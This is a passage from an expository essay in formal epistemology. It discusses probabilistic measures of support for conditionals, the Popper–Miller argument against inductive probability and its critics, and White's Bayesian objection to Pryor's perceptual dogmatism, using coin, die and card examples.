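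Rott (2023), in *Conditionals, Support and Connexivity*, regards the failure of this rule as the hallmark of conditionals that express difference-making. Nobody should infer "If you pay an extra fee, the letter will be delivered" from "If you pay an extra fee, the letter will be delivered by express", since the letter will arrive anyway. In his own theory, which goes back to 1986, one accepts "if e, h" when one would believe h on the supposition that e but not on the supposition that not-e.

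Rott doubts that contraposition has anything to do with support, and holds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Tuesday example supports his claim that it is not sufficient. "If she was born on a Tuesday, she is healthy" and "If she is ill, she was not born on a Tuesday" have conditional probabilities of 0.99 and 0.86, which are both high although the day is irrelevant. Crupi and Iacona's numerical measure avoids this problem by giving the conditional a score of 0. As Rott says, contraposition only helps them choose this measure, whereas in the version of their theory without numbers it is supposed to capture support itself.

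Rott's preferred numerical measure is P(h|e) − P(h|not-e), which psychologists call ΔP. The card experiments also used it to measure relevance. He compares it with others, including one he names after the biostatistician Mindel Sheps, which divides ΔP by 1 − P(h|not-e), the largest value ΔP could take. Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz recommend the Sheps measure for conditionals. Four conditionals about the patient show how far the theories differ.

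| Conditional | Material conditional | Conditional probability | Crupi and Iacona | ΔP | Sheps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the result is positive, she has the disease | 0.911 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| If she is healthy, the result is negative | 0.911 | 0.910 | 0.083 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| If the result is negative, she is healthy | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.889 | 0.091 | 0.988 |
| If she was born on a Tuesday, she is healthy | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

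A doctor would presumably accept the second and third conditionals and reject the other two. Crupi and Iacona's measure gives the first two the same low score, because each is the contraposition of the other. They could reply that being healthy hardly affects the result, since 91% of healthy patients test negative and so do 90% of all patients. But almost all patients are healthy, so this compares healthy people mostly with themselves. ΔP compares them with the sick, of whom only 10% test negative, and gives the second conditional a more sensible 0.81. But it scores the third conditional too low, because it always gives "if e, h" and "if not-e, not-h" the same value. On this measure, a negative result seems to support health as little as a positive one supports disease.

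The Sheps measure fits the doctor's judgement in all four rows, at least in this example. But Rott notes that van Rooij and Schulz have not worked out which rules of inference it would support, while Crupi and Iacona have done so for their own measure.

Rott also proves that none of these measures, nor the plain increase P(h|e) − P(h), ever exceeds P(h|e) when e supports h. So if a conditional scores high on any of them, its consequent is probable given its antecedent. The material conditional errs in the other direction, since its probability is never below P(h|e) and can be 0.999 even when e makes h impossible.

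## A possibly two-headed coin and Popper and Miller's argument against induction

A woman is about to toss a coin that is either two-headed or fair, and she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Let e be "the coin lands heads" and h be "the coin is two-headed". If the coin lands heads, h becomes more probable, but the material conditional e ⊃ h, "the coin lands tails or it is two-headed", becomes less probable.

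| Case | Probability before the toss | Probability after heads | e ⊃ h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed, lands heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | true |
| Fair, lands heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | false |
| Fair, lands tails | 1/4 | 0 | true |

Let h be the hypothesis that the coin is two-headed rather than fair, and let e be the evidence that it lands heads. Learning e raises the probability of h from 1/2 to 2/3. The material conditional "if e, then h" is false only when a fair coin lands heads, so learning e lowers its probability from 3/4 to 2/3. This drop of 1/12 equals the gap between the conditional's initial probability and P(h|e), which is P(not-e) × P(not-h|e) = 1/4 × 1/3.

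For any e and h, once e is certain, e ⊃ h has the probability P(h|e), so learning e lowers the probability of e ⊃ h by the gap, P(e ⊃ h) − P(h|e). The gap is never negative, so learning e never raises the probability of e ⊃ h, and the gap is zero only if e was already certain or already guaranteed h. Before the toss, 1/4 of the 3/4 probability of e ⊃ h came from the chance of tails, which would have made e ⊃ h true whichever coin it was. Seeing heads removes that 1/4, and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining cases makes up only part of the loss.

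### The argument of 1983

Karl Popper and David Miller used this fall in probability to argue that probability leaves no room for induction, which is reasoning from evidence to conclusions that go beyond it. Popper had opposed induction since the 1930s. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, traces his position to David Hume's objection that any defence of induction from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what needs defending. Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach accepted the objection but kept induction. Popper concluded that scientists must do without it and instead propose theories, test their predictions and discard those that fail. Norton thinks this does not describe successful science. When evolutionary biology and climate science came under attack, their official defences relied on inductive inferences throughout.

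Many philosophers answer Hume by pointing to cases like the coin. The evidence does not prove that the coin is two-headed, but it makes this more probable, and they call that inductive support. In a two-page article, Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, replied that such support is an illusion. Their argument has five steps:

1. The hypothesis h is equivalent to "(h or e) and (h or not-e)".
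2. The change in the probability of h is the sum of the changes for these two parts.
3. "h or e" follows from e, so e supports it by deduction.
4. "h or not-e" is "all of h that goes beyond e".
5. Learning e never raises the probability of "h or not-e".

Popper and Miller concluded that evidence e supports a hypothesis only by entailing part of it, and counts against the rest. They called the result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability".

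"h or not-e" is the material conditional e ⊃ h, the weakest proposition that, together with e, entails h. "h or e" is the strongest proposition that follows from both h and e. For the coin, h entails e, so "h or e" is the same proposition as e.

| Proposition | Before | After heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h: two-headed | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| h or e: lands heads | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
| h or not-e: two-headed, or lands tails | 3/4 | 2/3 | −1/12 |

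On Popper and Miller's reading, the coin's landing heads proves one part of the hypothesis h, raising that part's probability by 1/4, and counts against the other part, lowering its probability by 1/12. The net effect is that the probability of h rises by 1/6.

### The two terms in general

To see why the changes add up, note that "h or e" and "h or not-e" cannot both be false, since the first is true when e is true and the second is true when e is false. As with the two opposite conditionals about Sue's job offer, their probabilities therefore add up to 1 plus the probability that both are true, which here is P(h). So

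P(h) = P(h or e) + P(h or not-e) − 1.

This equation holds before and after she learns e. Subtracting the old equation from the new one cancels the 1s, so the change in P(h) is the sum of the changes in the other two probabilities.

"h or e" rises to 1. Its probability used to fall short of 1 by the probability that h and e are both false, so

**change in "h or e" = P(not-e) × P(not-h|not-e).**

The change in "h or not-e" is minus the gap:

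**change in "h or not-e" = −P(not-e) × P(not-h|e).**

Both formulas contain P(not-e), so e supports h exactly when not-h is more probable given not-e than given e, and nobody disputes this algebra.

Popper and Miller added that the more content the evidence has, the more strongly it counts against "h or not-e". That is correct if P(h|e) stays the same while P(e) falls. But if e is a run of heads, a longer run also makes h more probable, so the probability of "h or not-e" drops by less.

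| Evidence e | P(h\|e) | Change in h | Change in "h or e" | Change in "h or not-e" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.667 | +0.167 | +0.250 | −0.083 |
| 2 heads in a row | 0.800 | +0.300 | +0.375 | −0.075 |
| 3 heads in a row | 0.889 | +0.389 | +0.438 | −0.049 |
| 10 heads in a row | 0.999 | +0.499 | +0.500 | −0.0005 |

After ten heads, the woman is almost certain that the coin is two-headed and that the next toss will land heads. If Popper and Miller are right, no part of that confidence is inductive.

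### Does "h or not-e" include everything that h adds to e?

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1984 that "h or not-e" is not the part of h that goes beyond e. Suppose the woman will toss her coin twice, and take the hypothesis "both tosses land heads". Most people would say that this adds "the second toss lands heads" to "the first toss lands heads". The probability that the second toss lands heads is 3/4 at the start and rises to 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 after the first lands heads. So the first toss supports a claim about a toss that has not happened yet, which is what people ordinarily mean by induction.

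On Popper and Miller's account, what the hypothesis adds to the evidence is "the first toss lands tails, or the second lands heads". The probability of this statement falls from 7/8 to 5/6 when we learn that the first toss lands heads. It is the weakest statement that, added to "the first toss lands heads", gives "both tosses land heads". But it doesn't contain everything in the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. "The second toss lands heads" follows from the hypothesis and goes beyond the evidence, yet "the first toss lands tails, or the second lands heads" does not entail it.

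The essay *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, on the website Intellectual Mathematics, generalizes the objection. Most consequences of h follow only from e and "h or not-e" together, not from either alone. One such consequence is h itself, whenever neither e nor "h or not-e" settles it alone. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, and Colin Howson wrote in 1994 that philosophers had almost uniformly rejected step 4.

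Popper and Miller replied to Jeffrey by challenging their critics to produce a better account of what goes beyond e, and later said that finding one was a problem for believers in induction, not for them. Alberto Mura in 1990 and Andrew Elby in 1994 were among those who tried. But the challenge doesn't defend Popper and Miller's proof, because a proof with a doubtful premise fails even if nobody has a better premise.

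In 1987 Popper and Miller gave a second answer. They accepted the facts about such examples but said that the objection "misses its mark" because none of the examples shows positive support without some "deductive dependence" between evidence and conclusion. In the coin example, "the first toss lands heads" and "the second toss lands heads" both entail "at least one of the two lands heads". As before, the increase of 1/12 in the probability that the second toss lands heads is the sum of two changes, an increase of 1/8 for "at least one of the two lands heads" and a decrease of 1/24 for "the first toss lands tails or the second lands heads".

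As Intellectual Mathematics points out, this defends a different claim. The algebra alone shows that e never supports h unless the two have some consequence in common. Any two propositions share the consequence "h or e" unless it is a logical truth, which means that h must be true whenever e is false. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* argues from this that one cannot confine induction to cases without deductive relations. Yesterday's sunrise would be purely inductive evidence for tomorrow's only if the sun were certain to rise tomorrow had it not risen yesterday. Learning that it rose yesterday could then only make tomorrow's sunrise less probable, so Popper and Miller have defined pure induction so that it can never be favourable.

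A comparison makes the weakness of step 4 clearer. Let X be a claim that the woman might add to "the first toss lands heads", and suppose that rain tomorrow has probability 3/4 and is independent of the coin.

| X | P(X) before | P(X) after heads | "Tails first, or X" before | "Tails first, or X" after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second toss lands heads | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| It rains tomorrow | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.813 | 0.750 |
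| The second toss lands tails | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.167 |

Heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more probable, leaves the probability of rain unchanged and makes tails on the second less probable. "Tails first, or X" becomes less probable whichever of these X is, so its fall cannot show whether the woman has learned anything about X. The fall shows only that she used to give some probability to tails on the first toss, which would have made "tails first, or X" true whatever X was.

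### Other ways to divide h

If "h or not-e" is not the only candidate, one can ask whether other divisions of h give the same result. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (Giordano, 2022) describes a family of them. Each divides the cases in which h is false into two groups, a and b, and puts all of those in which e is true into a. Then h is equivalent to "(h or a) and (h or b)", the changes still add up, and "h or a" still follows from e. Popper and Miller put every case in which e and h are both false into b, but some of those cases could go into a instead.

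For two tosses of the woman's coin, let b be "the coin is fair and lands tails twice". Then "h or a" is "the coin lands heads at least once in two tosses", which follows from the first toss landing heads.

| Part of "the coin is two-headed" | Before | After heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands heads at least once in two tosses | 7/8 | 1 | +1/8 |
| Two-headed, or lands tails twice | 5/8 | 2/3 | +1/24 |

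The two changes again sum to 1/6, but now both are positive. If "two-headed, or lands tails twice" is what the hypothesis adds to the evidence, then the evidence supports that addition.

Popper and Miller would answer that this part still shares a consequence with e, since both entail "it is not the case that the first toss lands tails and the second heads". Removing that consequence leaves "h or not-e", whose probability still falls by 1/12. Their division is indeed the only one in the family that removes everything e entails, but this is an advantage only if what remains is exactly what induction is supposed to reach, and the coin's second toss shows that it is not. Giordano finds the arguments of Michael Redhead (1985) and Elby for other divisions convincing.

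Isaac Levi pointed out one of these alternative divisions in 1984, but he used it to strengthen the attack on induction. Once the coin has landed heads, "two-headed", "two-headed, or lands tails twice" and "two-headed, or lands tails first" are equivalent, and each has probability 2/3. Yet landing heads raises the probability of the first by 1/6 and the second by 1/24, and lowers that of the third by 1/12. Levi held that evidence should give equal support to propositions that are equivalent given that evidence, so inductive support cannot be an increase in probability.

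His requirement fits support in the sense of a high posterior probability, which is the same for all three propositions. It does not fit support in the sense of an increase in probability, because the three started with different probabilities. "Two-headed, or lands tails first" started at 3/4, and a third of that came from the possibility of tails, which the toss has ruled out. Someone who wants to know what difference the toss made seems to have no reason to ignore that loss.

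J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman tried to reverse the argument by writing h as two claims joined by "or" instead of "and", namely "h and e" and "h and not-e". The changes in these claims' probabilities also add up to the change in the probability of h. Learning e refutes "h and not-e", so its probability drops to 0 by deduction. The probability of "h and e" rises from P(e)P(h|e) to P(h|e), though e does not entail it. By Popper and Miller's own reasoning, then, all countersupport would be deductive and all positive support inductive.

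*On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction* rejects this, because Dunn and Hellman's pieces are not parts of h. A hypothesis should entail its parts, but "the coin is two-headed" does not in general entail "it is two-headed and such-and-such happened". The objection seems right, and the paper supports Redhead's criticism instead. Still, the reversal is a useful warning that an equation splitting one number into a positive and a negative term does not show which term has anything to do with deduction.

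### Evidence that refutes the hypothesis

Donald Gillies defended the argument in 1986 without relying on step 4. He reasoned that since "h or e" follows logically from e, its gain must be purely deductive support. Any inductive support must therefore lie in the other term, which is never positive.

Burke Townsend criticised this account of the deductive part in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989). The gain for "h or e" is 1 − P(h or e), which is positive for practically any hypothesis and any evidence, even when the evidence refutes the hypothesis. Suppose a fair die lands even, and h is "the throw is a three". The probability of "a three or an even number" rises from 2/3 to 1, a gain of 1/3. The probability of "a three or an odd number", which is the same as "an odd number", falls from 1/2 to 0. The two changes add up to −1/6, the correct change for "a three".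 If the gain of 1/3 is deductive support for the hypothesis, then an even throw deductively supports the claim that it was a three. A self-contradictory hypothesis would also receive deductive support.

According to Intellectual Mathematics, Popper and Miller were more careful than Gillies and never simply identified the gain for "h or e" with deductive support. In 1987 they treated "h or not-e" as the pure case, with no deductive link to e. Like Levi, they assumed that inductive support stays the same when a hypothesis is replaced by one that is equivalent given e. Since h and "h or not-e" are equivalent given e, the inductive support for h must equal that for "h or not-e", which is never positive.

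The die is a problem here too. Given an even throw, "a three" and "odd" are equivalent, since both are false. By the assumption, the even throw gives them equal inductive support, which must be −1/2 because "odd" is the pure case. But the probability of "a three" fell by only 1/6, so the difference of 1/3 has to be deductive support for "a three" from evidence that rules it out.

I. J. Good criticised the argument in 1984 and made a related complaint in 1990. He noted that "h or e" is deducible from e whatever h may be. By the same reasoning, we would have to say that whenever e refutes h, it really refutes only "h or not-e" and leaves the other part, "h or e", supported, and Good thought nobody would talk that way.

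Here Popper and Miller have a good reply. Let h be Euclidean geometry, and suppose the evidence e is that all of Euclid's axioms hold except the parallel postulate. Then e refutes h, but "h or e" amounts to the remaining axioms, and it makes sense to say that those survive. Intellectual Mathematics gives this example and locates the fault in their argument elsewhere. Pythagoras's theorem follows from h but not from e. It also doesn't follow from "h or not-e", which means only that if the other axioms hold, so does the parallel postulate. Dividing h into "h or e" and "h or not-e" therefore loses the theorem, just as the same division lost the coin's second toss.

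### Is support for something deducible always deductive?

Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, granted the division of h for the sake of argument but attacked step 3, using two sets of probabilities.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| P(e and h) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P(e and not-h) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P(not-e and h) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| P(not-e and not-h) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
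| Change in h on learning e | 0.5 to 0.6 (+0.1) | 0.7 to 0.6 (−0.1) |
| Change in "h or e" | 0.7 to 1 (+0.3) | 0.9 to 1 (+0.1) |
| Change in "h or not-e" | 0.8 to 0.6 (−0.2) | 0.8 to 0.6 (−0.2) |

In the first example e supports h, and in the second it countersupports h. The loss for "h or not-e" is the same in both, and so are the logical relations between e, h and their combinations. The two columns could even describe two people's opinions about the same e and h. If all positive support were purely deductive, nothing would explain why e raises the probability of h in one case and lowers it in the other.

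The explanation lies in how much probability "h or e" gains when someone learns e. Logic guarantees that its probability ends at 1, but its starting probability depends on her earlier opinions. Eells therefore distinguishes deductive support, which either guarantees a conclusion or does not, from support for something that happens to be deducible. Only the second comes in degrees, and he regards those degrees as inductive because they measure how far someone's opinion should change when she learns from experience.

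Popper and Miller could accept the point about words and still say that e raises the probability only of what it entails, which nobody needs induction to learn. Eells concedes the mathematical part of this. He thinks the weaker conclusion is harmless, since whether e supports h still depends on more than deduction. But believers in induction should worry if evidence never supports any claim beyond itself, whatever name they give to the support. Eells's examples do not remove that worry by themselves. The worry goes away because the claim that causes it depends on step 4. Heads on the coin's first toss does raise the probability of heads on the second, which it does not entail.

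### Support for h without support for its consequences

Giordano thinks the dispute over divisions hides a simpler problem. Evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of everything the hypothesis entails. He calls this the Bayesian transitivity paradox, and credits Redhead with a brief remark connecting it to Popper and Miller. "Two-headed" entails "two-headed, or lands tails", yet when the coin lands heads, the probability of the first rises by 1/6 and that of the second falls by 1/12.

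Posterior probabilities behave differently, because if h entails k, then P(k|e) is at least as high as P(h|e). But k may have been more probable than h beforehand, so its probability may have less room to rise. The probability of "heads at least once in two tosses" was already 7/8, so it could rise by only 1/8, while the probability of "two-headed", which entails heads at least once, rose by 1/6.

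Giordano then shows that a version of the result holds for any measure of support, probabilistic or not. Suppose that the support for h is the sum of the support for a deductive part and an inductive part, and that the deductive part gets at least as much support as h because it is a consequence of h. Then the inductive part can't get positive support. So anyone who wants inductive support must give up either the assumption that support adds or the assumption that a consequence always gets at least as much support as what entails it. The second assumption fails in the division with "heads at least once in two tosses". The first fails in Jeffrey's kind of division, where "both tosses land heads" is divided into "heads first" and "heads second". There the parts gain 1/4 and 1/12, while the hypothesis gains only 5/24.

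This explains well why critics kept producing divisions that Popper and Miller could reject. But the failure of support to reach a hypothesis's consequences still matters. A report that every raven seen so far is black is interesting because it seems to support claims about ravens not yet seen. If it raised the probability of "all ravens are black" but not the probability that the next raven is black, few people would care about the increase.

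In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Gemes takes this as a reason to amend Rudolf Carnap's standard definition, on which evidence confirms whatever it makes more probable. Suppose June's daughters Laura and Sophie have taken the bar exam, and June's secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. June is relieved, because this makes it more probable that both passed. If each daughter independently had a probability of 1/2 of passing, the probability that both passed rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But the probability that Sophie passed falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so June has no reason to be relieved about Sophie.

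Gemes proposes that e really confirms h only if it raises the probability of h and of every part of h's content. On the usual view, the content of h consists of all its consequences except logical truths. One of these is "h or not-e", and e lowers its probability unless e makes h certain, so evidence that left h uncertain would never really confirm it. This is Popper and Miller's result, but Gemes uses it to argue that the usual view of content is wrong. That view also implies that Newton's laws share content with any crackpot theory, because both entail "Newton's laws or the crackpot theory", and that a white raven proves part of "all ravens are black", namely "all ravens are black, or this is a white raven".

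Roughly, his replacement counts a consequence of h as part of h's content only if h has no stronger consequence built from the same elementary sentences. This excludes "two-headed, or lands tails", because "two-headed" is a stronger consequence and uses no additional elementary sentence. "The second toss lands heads" can still count as part of the content, and the evidence supports it.

Gemes's definition gives the right answers in these cases, but it depends on which sentences are elementary. A language could have a single word, "flipsome", for "two-headed, or lands tails on the first toss", and treat "the coin is flipsome" as elementary. That sentence would then be part of the content of "the coin is two-headed", and it would lose probability when the coin landed heads. To avoid this result, Gemes has to say that "the coin is flipsome" is not naturally an elementary sentence. That seems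 right, though the definition doesn't explain why.

### What the choice of prior probabilities does

The fall in e ⊃ h does not show that induction is impossible. Martin and colleagues describe another of Popper's complaints about probability, which is harder to answer. If two hypotheses both entail the evidence, learning the evidence multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so whichever was more probable before is still more probable afterwards. Popper called this "shattering".

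In their adaptation of one of his examples, one hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are all white. Researchers who look at swans only in Raleigh will never change the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities. Popper also argued that the evidence available in 1917 fitted Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation equally well, so any preference between them would have come from prior opinion.

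It is reasonable that evidence favours neither of two hypotheses that predict it equally well. But the complaint does show how much depends on the probabilities one starts with. Suppose the woman's alternatives had been a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads on the first toss and tails ever after, with probability 1/2 each. Heads on the first toss would have raised the probability of the trick coin from 1/2 to 2/3, just as it did for the two-headed coin, but the probability of heads on the second toss would have fallen from 1/4 to 1/6.

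Both women obey the laws of probability, yet one takes heads as a sign of more heads and the other takes it as a sign of tails. So these laws do not justify expecting the future to resemble the past, and Hume's question remains unanswered. Popper would have been right if he had claimed only that. But Popper and Miller also claimed that probabilities cannot even represent support for what lies beyond the evidence, and the woman with the possibly two-headed coin is a counterexample to that.

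Popper also held that science looks for theories with a lot of content, and that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. Martin and colleagues consider this criticism much less controversial. It is an objection to judging theories by their posterior probability alone. An improbable theory can still gain a lot of support from a successful prediction, and measures of increase are meant to capture that gain.

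### Replacing probability with possibility

Most critics object to how Popper and Miller divide h. Martin and colleagues instead treat the fact that "h or not-e" becomes less probable as a defect of probability, and propose a method that gives hypotheses no prior probabilities. The method requires only that each basic hypothesis assign probabilities to the possible evidence.

Their method first scores how well a basic hypothesis fits a result, by dividing the probability that the hypothesis gives the result by the highest probability that any basic hypothesis gives it. For the fair coin, heads scores 0.5/1 = 0.5, because the two-headed coin makes heads certain. Tails scores 0.5/0.5 = 1. The *possibility* of a hypothesis, given the observed result, is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result that scores no higher than the observed one. Statisticians would call this a p-value.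 After heads, the fair coin has possibility 1/2, because only heads scores 0.5 or less. The two-headed coin has possibility 1.

A hypothesis that covers several cases is as possible as the most possible of them. The *necessity* of a hypothesis is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, and it serves as a lower bound on the hypothesis's probability. After heads, the necessity of "two-headed" is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Before the toss it was 0, because the method starts from complete ignorance about which coin it is.

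The possibility of a combined hypothesis is the largest possibility among its parts, not their sum, so joining many hypotheses that are weakly compatible with the data does not build up support. In their example, ten trials have all succeeded. The hypothesis that the long-run success rate lies between 0.7 and 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42, but its necessity is 0 because rates outside that range fit the ten successes best.

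Martin and colleagues evaluate "h or not-e" by asking which basic hypotheses, together with the observed result, would entail it. Once the coin has landed heads, only "two-headed" does, so "two-headed, or lands tails" has the same necessity as "two-headed", namely 1/2. In general, "h or not-e" has positive necessity whenever every rival to h has a possibility below 1. They conclude that on their method, but not on the Bayesian one, evidence can strengthen the part of h that Popper and Miller said it must weaken.

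The conclusion depends on measuring the rise from 0, which is the wrong starting point for "two-headed, or lands tails". Before the toss, even someone who has no idea which coin she holds can say that this proposition has probability at least 1/2, because it is certain if the coin is two-headed and has probability 1/2 if the coin is fair. After the coin lands heads, the lower bound is still 1/2.

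In other cases too, the lower bound for "h or not-e" can only stay the same or fall, as the probability did. Before the evidence arrives, the bound is 1 minus the highest probability that any rival to h gives to e. Afterwards, it is 1 minus the highest possibility of any rival. A rival's possibility is the probability it gives to all the results that score no higher than e. Those results include e itself, so the possibility is at least as high as the probability the rival gives to e.

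Martin and colleagues have other reasons for their method. If a basic hypothesis is true, there is at most a 5% chance that the evidence will give it a possibility of 0.05 or less, and this holds without any prior probabilities. That may be a good reason to use the method in statistics, but Popper and Miller's theorem isn't one. Any number that includes an amount for the cases in which e is false loses that amount when e turns out to be true, whether the number is a probability or a lower bound on one.

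## Seeming to see a hand, and the same result in the theory of perception

Someone looks at the end of her arm and seems to see a hand. Let e be "it seems to me that I have a hand" and h be "I have a hand". The material conditional e ⊃ h is false only if she seems to have a hand but has none, perhaps because she has a perfect plastic replica, or because she is a brain in a vat fed experiences by a machine. So e ⊃ h amounts to "no such appearance is misleading me". Philosophers of perception disagree about whether she needs a reason to believe this before her experience can justify her belief that h.

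### Pryor's dogmatism

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, argues that she does not. He starts from G. E. Moore, who offered "Here is one hand, and here is another" as a proof that there are external objects, and admitted he could not prove the premise. Pryor thinks Moore could still know it. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, having an experience that represents h as true is enough to justify believing h, and this justification does not rest on justification for believing anything else.

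Pryor calls such justification immediate, and contrasts it with the justification of a driver who sees her gas gauge at "E" and concludes that she is out of gas. Her justification rests partly on what she knows about cars and gauges. Someone who sees a light ahead and believes there is one needs no such background knowledge.

Immediate justification can still be defeated. If the words "You are a brain in a vat" ran along the bottom of her visual field, she would have to rule that out before trusting her eyes. But as long as she has no reason to suspect an illusion, she doesn't need a reason to rule one out.

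Pryor responds to a sceptic who argues from two premises. The first is that any justification for thinking that no demon is deceiving us has to come partly from perception. The second is that perception justifies nothing until we have that justification. Together they imply that perception justifies nothing and that we have no justification for thinking that no demon is deceiving us. Pryor grants the first premise for the sake of argument and uses dogmatism to reject the second.

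### White's objection

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, uses probability theory to argue that the second premise is needed after all. Suppose the woman's probability for h is 0.9 before she looks. She is certain that she will seem to see a hand if she has one, and thinks there is a 0.2 probability that she will seem to see one if she has none.

| Case | Before looking | After e | e ⊃ h |
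|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, and seems to see one | 0.90 | 0.978 | true |
| No hand, but seems to see one | 0.02 | 0.022 | false |
| No hand, and doesn't seem to see one | 0.08 | 0 | true |

The experience raises P(h) from 0.9 to about 0.978 and lowers P(e ⊃ h) from 0.98 to about 0.978. The fall is tiny, but it is an instance of the theorem from the dispute over induction, that learning e never raises the probability of e ⊃ h. Since h entails e ⊃ h, it can never be the more probable of the two. Therefore

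new P(h) ≤ new P(e ⊃ h) ≤ old P(e ⊃ h).

Her later confidence in h cannot exceed her earlier confidence in e ⊃ h. If her earlier confidence had been 0.5, seeming to see a hand could not have made her more than 50% confident that she had one. White takes degrees of justification to correspond to degrees of rational confidence, and concludes that an experience justifies belief in h only for someone who already has independent justification for thinking that the experience is not misleading.

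He supports this with a thought experiment, which the lecture notes *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) retell. While Jack sleeps, experimenters draw one of three cards. If they draw card A, they replace his hands with fakes. If they draw card B, they leave him alone, and if they draw card C, they cut off his hands. Jack wakes with his arms under the sheets, knowing the setup but not which card was drawn, so he should assign probability 2/3 to not having fake hands. He then lifts his arms and sees hands. This rules out only card C, so the probability falls to 1/2. White challenges the dogmatist to explain why an ordinary person looking at her hands should reason differently.

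The ceiling is a weaker requirement than it first appears. If we add 97 more cards like C to the pack, only one card in 100 leads to fake hands. Jack is then 99% confident of e ⊃ h before he looks, but when hands appear he should still be only 50% confident that they are his own. As with the two balls in the bag, his earlier confidence in e ⊃ h came almost entirely from doubting e. To be confident that the hands are his own once they appear, he needs a high P(h|e) beforehand.

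Pryor's dogmatist claim is about justification for believing propositions, and the triviality results suggest that no proposition always has the probability P(h|e). A dogmatist could therefore grant that a person needs a suitable conditional probability in advance, but deny that having one is justification for some further belief. White can answer that anyone with a high P(h|e) also has a high probability for e ⊃ h, which is a proposition.

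### Needing a belief without relying on it

Nico Silins accepts White's inequality but denies that it refutes dogmatism. Moretti sets out Silins's reply in *The Bayesian Objection*. Nobody can have an experience as of a hand without the concept of a hand, and anyone with that concept has justification for believing that a hand is a hand. But that trivial truth is not part of what justifies them in believing that there is a hand in front of them. Perhaps justification for e ⊃ h likewise always accompanies perceptual justification without being its source.

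Moretti objects that the dogmatist would then have to show that everyone has default justification for rejecting every conceivable illusion, which is much harder than showing that everyone has it for "a hand is a hand". The reply also lets Pryor keep the word "immediate" only by giving up his claim that someone can be justified in believing h even if she has no antecedent justification for thinking that she is not deceived.

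### Justification without a rise in probability

A second group of replies separates justification from probability. Peter Kung, in *On having no reason* (2010), describes a novice who knows nothing about a card game and spreads her confidence evenly over the outcomes. Later she learns the rules and finds that the odds are exactly the ones she had assigned. Her probabilities are unchanged, but she now has a reason for them that she lacked before.

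Kung is right about the game, and his example shows that justification can change while probability stays the same. This point is harder to apply to the hand. The novice learned the rules, and it is clear how they bear on the odds. The woman has learned only that she seems to see a hand, which she would also have learned if the hand were a good fake.

In an unpublished paper of 2007, Pryor himself replaced probabilities with a measure on which a proposition and its negation can both have low values. Someone with no opinion about e ⊃ h then need not be 50% confident that it is false. But this change alone does not remove the ceiling. Shafer's degrees of belief, which left part of the total uncommitted when Betty reported a fallen tree, are a measure of this kind. Under the standard rule for updating them, writing Bel for degree of belief,

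new Bel(h) = [Bel(e ⊃ h) − Bel(not-e)] / [1 − Bel(not-e)],

and this never exceeds the old Bel(e ⊃ h). Someone who starts with no belief at all in e ⊃ h ends with none in h. So a dogmatist who gives up ordinary probabilities has to change the rule for learning as well.

### What does she learn from the experience?

White's calculation starts from e, a proposition about the woman's own mind. Moretti, developing a reply from his paper *In defence of dogmatism* (2015), thinks this misrepresents Pryor, for whom the justification comes from having the experience, not from noticing that one has it. The belief that she seems to see a hand does support the hypothesis of a fake hand, since a fake would produce the same appearance. But the experience itself represents a hand as being there, and Moretti finds it implausible that this could support the hypothesis that there is none. White had anticipated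 this reply. He argues that if she should become less confident of e ⊃ h when she notices how things appear, she should also become less confident when she has the same experience and doesn't stop to consider it.

Moretti tests his view on an example in which a room has two red tables and two white ones. A hidden red light shines on one of the white tables, so it looks red. (*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* (McBride 2017) discusses a similar table.) A woman who knows all this stands in front of a randomly chosen table with her eyes shut.

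| Proposition | Eyes shut | Given that the table looks red |
|---|---|---|
| The table is red | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| It is not the white table under the red light | 3/4 | 2/3 |

According to Moretti, when she opens her eyes, her experience gives her enough prima facie justification to believe that the table is red. When she then reflects that the table looks red to her, this new belief overrides the experience, and she should be only 2/3 confident that it is red.

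It is odd that she loses justification merely by noticing how the table looks, when she knew about the light all along. Moretti's concession about reflection also limits his reply. The reply may work for a small child, who never thinks about appearances, but anyone who asks whether her experience could be misleading is already reflecting on it, so White's ceiling applies to her again.

In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist* (2016), Miller agrees that White updates on the wrong proposition, but thinks the right one is h itself. Nobody can conditionalize on an experience. The experience must first directly change the probability of some proposition, and conditionalization can then spread that change to others. The rules of probability do not determine which proposition's probability should change first. White assumes that only e's does. A dogmatist thinks the experience immediately justifies h,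 so she should raise the probability of h directly, along with that of e. If the woman becomes certain of e and raises P(h) to 0.99, P(e ⊃ h) also becomes 0.99, above the supposed ceiling of 0.98.

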